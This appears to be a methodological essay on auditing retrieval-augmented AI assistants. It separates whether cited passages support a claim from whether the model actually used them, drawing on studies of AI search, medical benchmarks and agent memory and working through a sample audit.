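Suppose a reader sees "Finland joined the EU in 1995 [1]" and wants to know whether it's true. They open passage [1], find the date and decide whether to trust the publisher. It doesn't matter to them whether the model read the year there or recalled it from training, because the passage is now their reason for believing the claim. A support score is useful to this reader because it estimates how often a citation will lead to a passage that supports the claim.

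Worledge and colleagues list question answering and fact-checking among the uses that need only corroborative attribution, meaning sources that agree with the output. Fact-checkers can therefore check a claim without access to the model.

For fact-checking, Worledge and colleagues assume that the sources are trustworthy, up to date and consistent with each other. Sources don't always meet those conditions, and a genuine source may not apply to the reader's case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes legal advice that cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the US appellate rules. The rule exists, so the advice passes a check for invented citations, but a different provision may apply depending on the type of party and the date. Knowing how the model arrived at its advice wouldn't tell the reader whether it cites the right rule.

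A supporting passage is enough for someone checking a particular claim against a good source. But auditors usually want to draw conclusions about answers nobody has checked yet, often on other subjects or after the documents have changed.

### Conclusions that depend on use

A hospital may want to know whether its assistant's answers will change when it corrects a document. Suppose its guideline gives a maximum daily dose of 4 grams, and an audit finds that the guideline supports 98% of the assistant's answers. The hospital then lowers the limit to 3 grams. If the model had been recalling "4 grams" from training, it may keep giving that dose. The audit couldn't have revealed this, because the guideline still matched what the model had learned. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a review of AI in liver medicine, recommends evaluating how guideline assistants perform after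 updates before clinicians rely on them. The paper on legal warrant proposes a similar test for legal assistants, in which auditors change the jurisdiction or effective date but keep the source on the topic in view.

An audit needs a separate test for withdrawn documents. When Model A follows its passages, it answers 1996 after we change the date in the passage, but still answers 1995 after we delete the passage. An assistant like this would pick up the hospital's corrections but might keep repeating advice from a guideline the hospital had withdrawn.

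Suppose a bank wants to assure its regulator that an assistant answers only from approved documents. All the questions in its audit concern current products, and the documents support every answer. Later, a customer asks about the repayment fee on an old loan that the documents don't mention, and the assistant gives a fee from a web page in its training data. The audit should have included questions that the documents can't answer. Even if the assistant had declined all of those, it might still draw on its training data when the documents do contain the answer.

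Support scores also can't show that a system is accurate because of retrieval. Suppose a company's assistant answers 95% of questions correctly, and the retrieved passages support every correct answer, but the same model answers 94% correctly without retrieval. If the company credits its search system for the accuracy and pays for a larger document collection, it will probably gain very little.

Accuracy may not carry over to private or new facts either. A law firm could test an assistant on famous court cases, find that nearly every answer is correct and supported, and then use it on clients' contracts. The model may have answered the test questions from memory, but it would have to get its answers about the contracts from their text. GPT-5 did much worse on Liu and colleagues' invented facts than on the real ones, even with the right passages in its prompt.

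A support score alone can't show that a source deserves credit for contributing to an answer. Suppose a search company pays publishers whenever their pages support an answer. Two newspapers report the same election result, and the company pays both even though the model was given only one of the pages. If the model recalled the result from training, the page it was given didn't supply the answer either. Worledge and colleagues say that compensating authors requires contributive attribution, which identifies the training sources that influenced the output, and so does confirming that a person's deleted data no longer affects a model. Some kinds of credit don't depend on use, though. A historian may owe credit to whoever published a discovery first, even after learning of it elsewhere.

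### Audits of AI search

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied how ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek search the web. They analysed conversations donated by 613 users and ran 1,000 prompts themselves. They split the answers into claims and used judge models to check whether web pages entailed each claim, starting with the citation next to the claim, then the answer's other citations, and finally pages that the search had returned but the answer hadn't cited. Human annotators agreed with 93% of the judgments in a sample.

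For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the uncited pages supported between 14% and 53% of all claims. Amani and colleagues conclude that these claims "rely on uncited search results", and that assistants may not be giving sources proper credit. This goes beyond their measurements, which tested whether a page entailed a claim, not whether the claim came from that page. ChatGPT's searches returned an average of about 43 pages per prompt, so a claim recalled from memory would have many chances to match one of them.

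The researchers also ran the prompts with web search disabled. When search was available, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it for 825 of the 1,000 prompts. Its answers to those 825 prompts scored an average of 3.29 out of 5 for factuality with search and 3.41 without it, so its training may well have already covered much of what it wrote. Checking which claims reappeared without search would have given the researchers better evidence about whether the uncited pages contributed.

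At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support on any of the pages, and Amani and colleagues suggest that these may have come from the models' memory. ChatGPT's unsupported claims scored 2.84 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them. False claims are less likely to match any page, wherever they come from, so unsupported claims would score lower even if memory were as reliable as search. The unsupported claims will also include some from pages that the model misread.

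Elsewhere, Amani and colleagues describe such claims as "unsupported by the observable search trace", which stays within what they measured. They also acknowledge having no access to the models' internal memory or training data.

The AI startup Oumi audited Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that the company collected overviews for 1,609 factual questions and compared each claim with the web page fragments the overview cited. About 91% of the overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their citations. The cited fragments supported 67% of the individual claims.

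These figures are useful to people who want to check an overview by following its links. But Webb also calls the unsupported third of the claims "hallucinated", defining a hallucination as a claim that the model's input doesn't support. Webb acknowledges that Oumi couldn't know what input Google's model had received. That input may have included the rest of a cited page, or pages that the overview didn't list. Oumi's data therefore show that the cited fragments didn't support a third of the claims, but can't establish whether the model's full input did.

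On a smaller set of 158 questions, Oumi compared overviews written by Gemini 2 in late 2025 with those written by Gemini 3 in early 2026. The share with a correct answer rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that was both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The newer model may rely more on memory, write longer answers, or cite different fragments. A support score can't distinguish between these explanations.

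News coverage of the Oumi audit was more careful on this point. A Miami Herald article called an overview "ungrounded" if it linked to websites that didn't completely support its information. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search engines and research agents, describes statements as unsupported by the sources a system listed. Neither description covers where the model got its information.

### Medical assistants with and without retrieval

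Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested whether retrieval made medical answers more accurate. They asked five models 50 questions about a German guideline on oral cancer, once without retrieval and once with five passages from the guideline. Both runs used the same system prompt, which called for an expert answer and didn't forbid the models from using what they already knew.

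An automated judge scored accuracy on a five-point scale without being told which answers had used retrieval. Retrieval raised the average score by 0.64 points. The gain was large for the three weaker models but small or statistically insignificant for DeepSeek and GPT-5. By contrast, "citation groundedness", calculated from the retrieval logs, rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%. The 0% was probably unavoidable, since a model that receives no passages can't cite one from the log. An audit that reported only groundedness could have made it seem that retrieval greatly improved every model.

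Vollmer and colleagues' conclusions stay close to their results. They say that retrieval made answers safer and easier to audit, and that accuracy improved mostly in the weaker models. Three medical experts also rated the answers, but they could tell which ones had used retrieval 98.5% of the time, so the researchers didn't rely on the ratings to establish that retrieval caused the improvement. They add that the judge's close agreement with the experts doesn't prove that the judge was free of the same bias.

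Bal and Puhan ran their biomedical system without passages and called this run a "clear causal anchor". Its answers addressed the questions much less well, so they concluded that the quality of the answers came mainly from retrieval, not the model's own knowledge. But the prompt in both runs told the model to report insufficient evidence if the documents lacked the answer, so without passages it may have declined questions that it could have answered from memory.

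Retrieval can also get credit for an improvement that came from another part of a system. In *Component-Level Contributions of Retrieval-Augmented LLM Post-Processing in Streaming Anomaly Detection*, Baek (2026) added a language model and then retrieval to a system that looks for faults in sensor data. With the larger of two language models, adding the model raised the F1 score by 0.050. Adding retrieval had no clear effect, and Baek could rule out a gain of more than 0.023. With the smaller model, Baek reports having too little data to set a useful limit on the gain from retrieval.

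### Private collections and agent memory

Fischer and colleagues tested whether documents supported the answers of Munin, their assistant for research papers, and whether the answers depended on those documents. With Qwen3.8 as the underlying model, the passages that Munin retrieved supported 54.0% of the claims in its answers, compared with 28.2% for a simpler system that gave the model five documents and had it answer once. They report that roughly twice as many claims "trace to a passage the model read itself", but their scorer checked only whether a passage supported each claim.

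Munin also had more passages that could match, 26 to 38 per answer compared with five abstracts. Fischer and colleagues argue that this didn't inflate the comparison because they scored each system against its own passages. But a claim is more likely to match a passage when there are more of them, whether or not the model took the claim from any of them. On the other hand, the scorer checked one passage at a time, so it didn't count claims that needed two passages together for support. We can't tell which effect was larger.

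The experiment with missing papers is better evidence that Munin depends on its documents. After the papers were removed, Munin with Qwen3.8 declined to answer 24 of the 27 questions it had previously answered correctly. The reported conclusion about how often Munin declines is limited to what that result supports.

Some benchmarks for agent memory also report "groundedness". *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 20 models remember conversations with a user. In the main test, each model built its own store of memories from the conversations, retrieved some of them and answered questions. "Grounded accuracy" counts only correct answers that the retrieved memories support. GPT-OSS-120B answered 61.6% of questions correctly, but its grounded accuracy was 46.4%, so the retrieved memories didn't support about a quarter of its correct answers. Those answers might have been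 guesses or inferences. Tao and colleagues call them "ungrounded-correct" and don't claim to know where they came from.

Support is probably better evidence that the model used a passage in this benchmark than in the audits of AI search, because the benchmark's conversations were generated for the test. A model is unlikely to have learned an invented user's details in training, though it might guess some common preferences.

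### A worked audit of 1,000 answers

Suppose an auditor tests a company's assistant on 1,000 questions, with five retrieved passages for each. A support check, which we assume makes no mistakes, shows that the cited passages support 900 of the answers. The auditor then asks those 900 questions several times each without the passages, using a prompt that allows the model to answer from memory. The model gives 540 of the original answers at least once and never gives the other 360. For the 540, the auditor changes the relevant fact in every passage that states it and asks again with the edited passages and the company's normal prompt. Of these answers, 430 change to match the edited passages and 110 don't.

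| Group | Answers | Share of the 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, never given closed-book | 360 | 40% |
| Supported, given closed-book, followed the altered passages | 430 | 48% |
| Supported, given closed-book, did not follow the altered passages | 110 | 12% |
| Not supported | 100 | – |

The auditor can report that the cited passages didn't support 100 of the answers. This doesn't show that those answers were false or came from memory, since the model could have misread a passage or cited the wrong one.

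The 360 answers probably depended on the context, because the model gave them only when it had passages. But the auditor compared five passages with none, which doesn't show whether the answers depended on the cited passage in particular. If passages [2] and [4] both state a fact and the model cites [2], it may have taken the fact from [4]. The passages may also have helped the model recall something it couldn't produce without a reminder. To report that the model used passage [2], the auditor would need to change only that passage and see whether the answer changes to match.

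The 430 answers followed the passages when the passages conflicted with the model's memory. The auditor may report that 430 of the 540 answers, or about 80%, changed when the documents did. If the questions are a random sample of those the company receives, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. This is good evidence about how the assistant will respond to similar corrections. It isn't evidence that the model took its original answers from the passages, because the model could have given the same answers from memory when its memory and the passages agreed.

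To find out whether the system would still give these 430 answers if the company withdrew the documents, the auditor would need to remove the documents and run the normal system again.

The 110 answers probably came from memory, though the model may have read some of the altered passages and rejected the new facts as implausible. The auditor can report that the answers didn't follow the altered passages and that the company shouldn't expect every correction to change the assistant's answers. If any answers changed to a third value or became refusals, the auditor should count them separately, because in those cases the model didn't simply keep what it remembered.

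If we accept the likely interpretation of the 360 and the 110, between 360 and 790 of the 900 supported answers (40% to 88%) came from the passages. The range is wide because the tests can't show where the other 430 came from. It would therefore be wrong to add the first two groups together and report that the model used the passages for 790 answers, or to report that 540 came from memory because the model could reproduce them.

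### Wording an auditor can defend

Words such as "grounded" and "verified" can leave unclear which relation an auditor tested. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent memory system that labels evidence "source-verified" when a quotation matches its source closely enough. They explain that the label doesn't establish that the quotation entails the attached claim, so it shows less than a support check would.

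An auditor can avoid this problem by describing the test and its result. The table uses the numbers from the worked audit.

| Conclusion | Wording the auditor can defend | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Support | "The cited passages supported 900 of 1,000 answers." | "The system based 90% of its answers on the documents." |
| Use of the context | "The model gave 360 of the supported answers only when it had retrieved passages, so these answers probably depended on the context." | "The model took these answers from the passages it cited." |
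| Undetermined origin | "For 430 answers, the model could answer without passages and also followed altered ones. Either source could have supplied the original answer." | "These answers came from the documents, because they changed when the documents did." |

An auditor who has run only a support check can still publish a useful result, but should add a sentence such as "We did not test whether the system used these passages to write its answers."

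Readers also need some details of the tests to judge these conclusions. At a minimum, an audit should disclose:

- What it counted as support, including whether it scored whole answers or separate claims, and how it treated claims that the passages don't mention.
- Which scorer it used, and how often that scorer agreed with people on a sample of the audit's own answers. Ding and colleagues found that choosing the scorer with the best average on other datasets was unreliable. On a new dataset, its AUROC was on average 0.172 below that of the best available scorer.
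- What text it compared with the answers, and whether that was everything the model had received. In an early version of Fischer and colleagues' evaluation, the logs left out passages from two stages of the system. Munin's advantage in support disappeared in three separate runs, then returned when they recorded all the passages.
- How it chose the questions, whether their answers were likely to be in the model's training data, and which answers it excluded. Oumi, for example, analysed only overviews whose citations all pointed to specific fragments of text that it could find.
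- The exact closed-book prompt, whether it allowed the model to answer from memory, and how many times the auditor asked each question.
- What the auditor changed or removed, whether in one passage or all of them, and how many answers followed the change, stayed the same or did something else.
- The number of answers whose origin remained undetermined. If the worked audit left out its 430, the other two groups would suggest that about 77% of the supported answers came from the context, when the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 88%.
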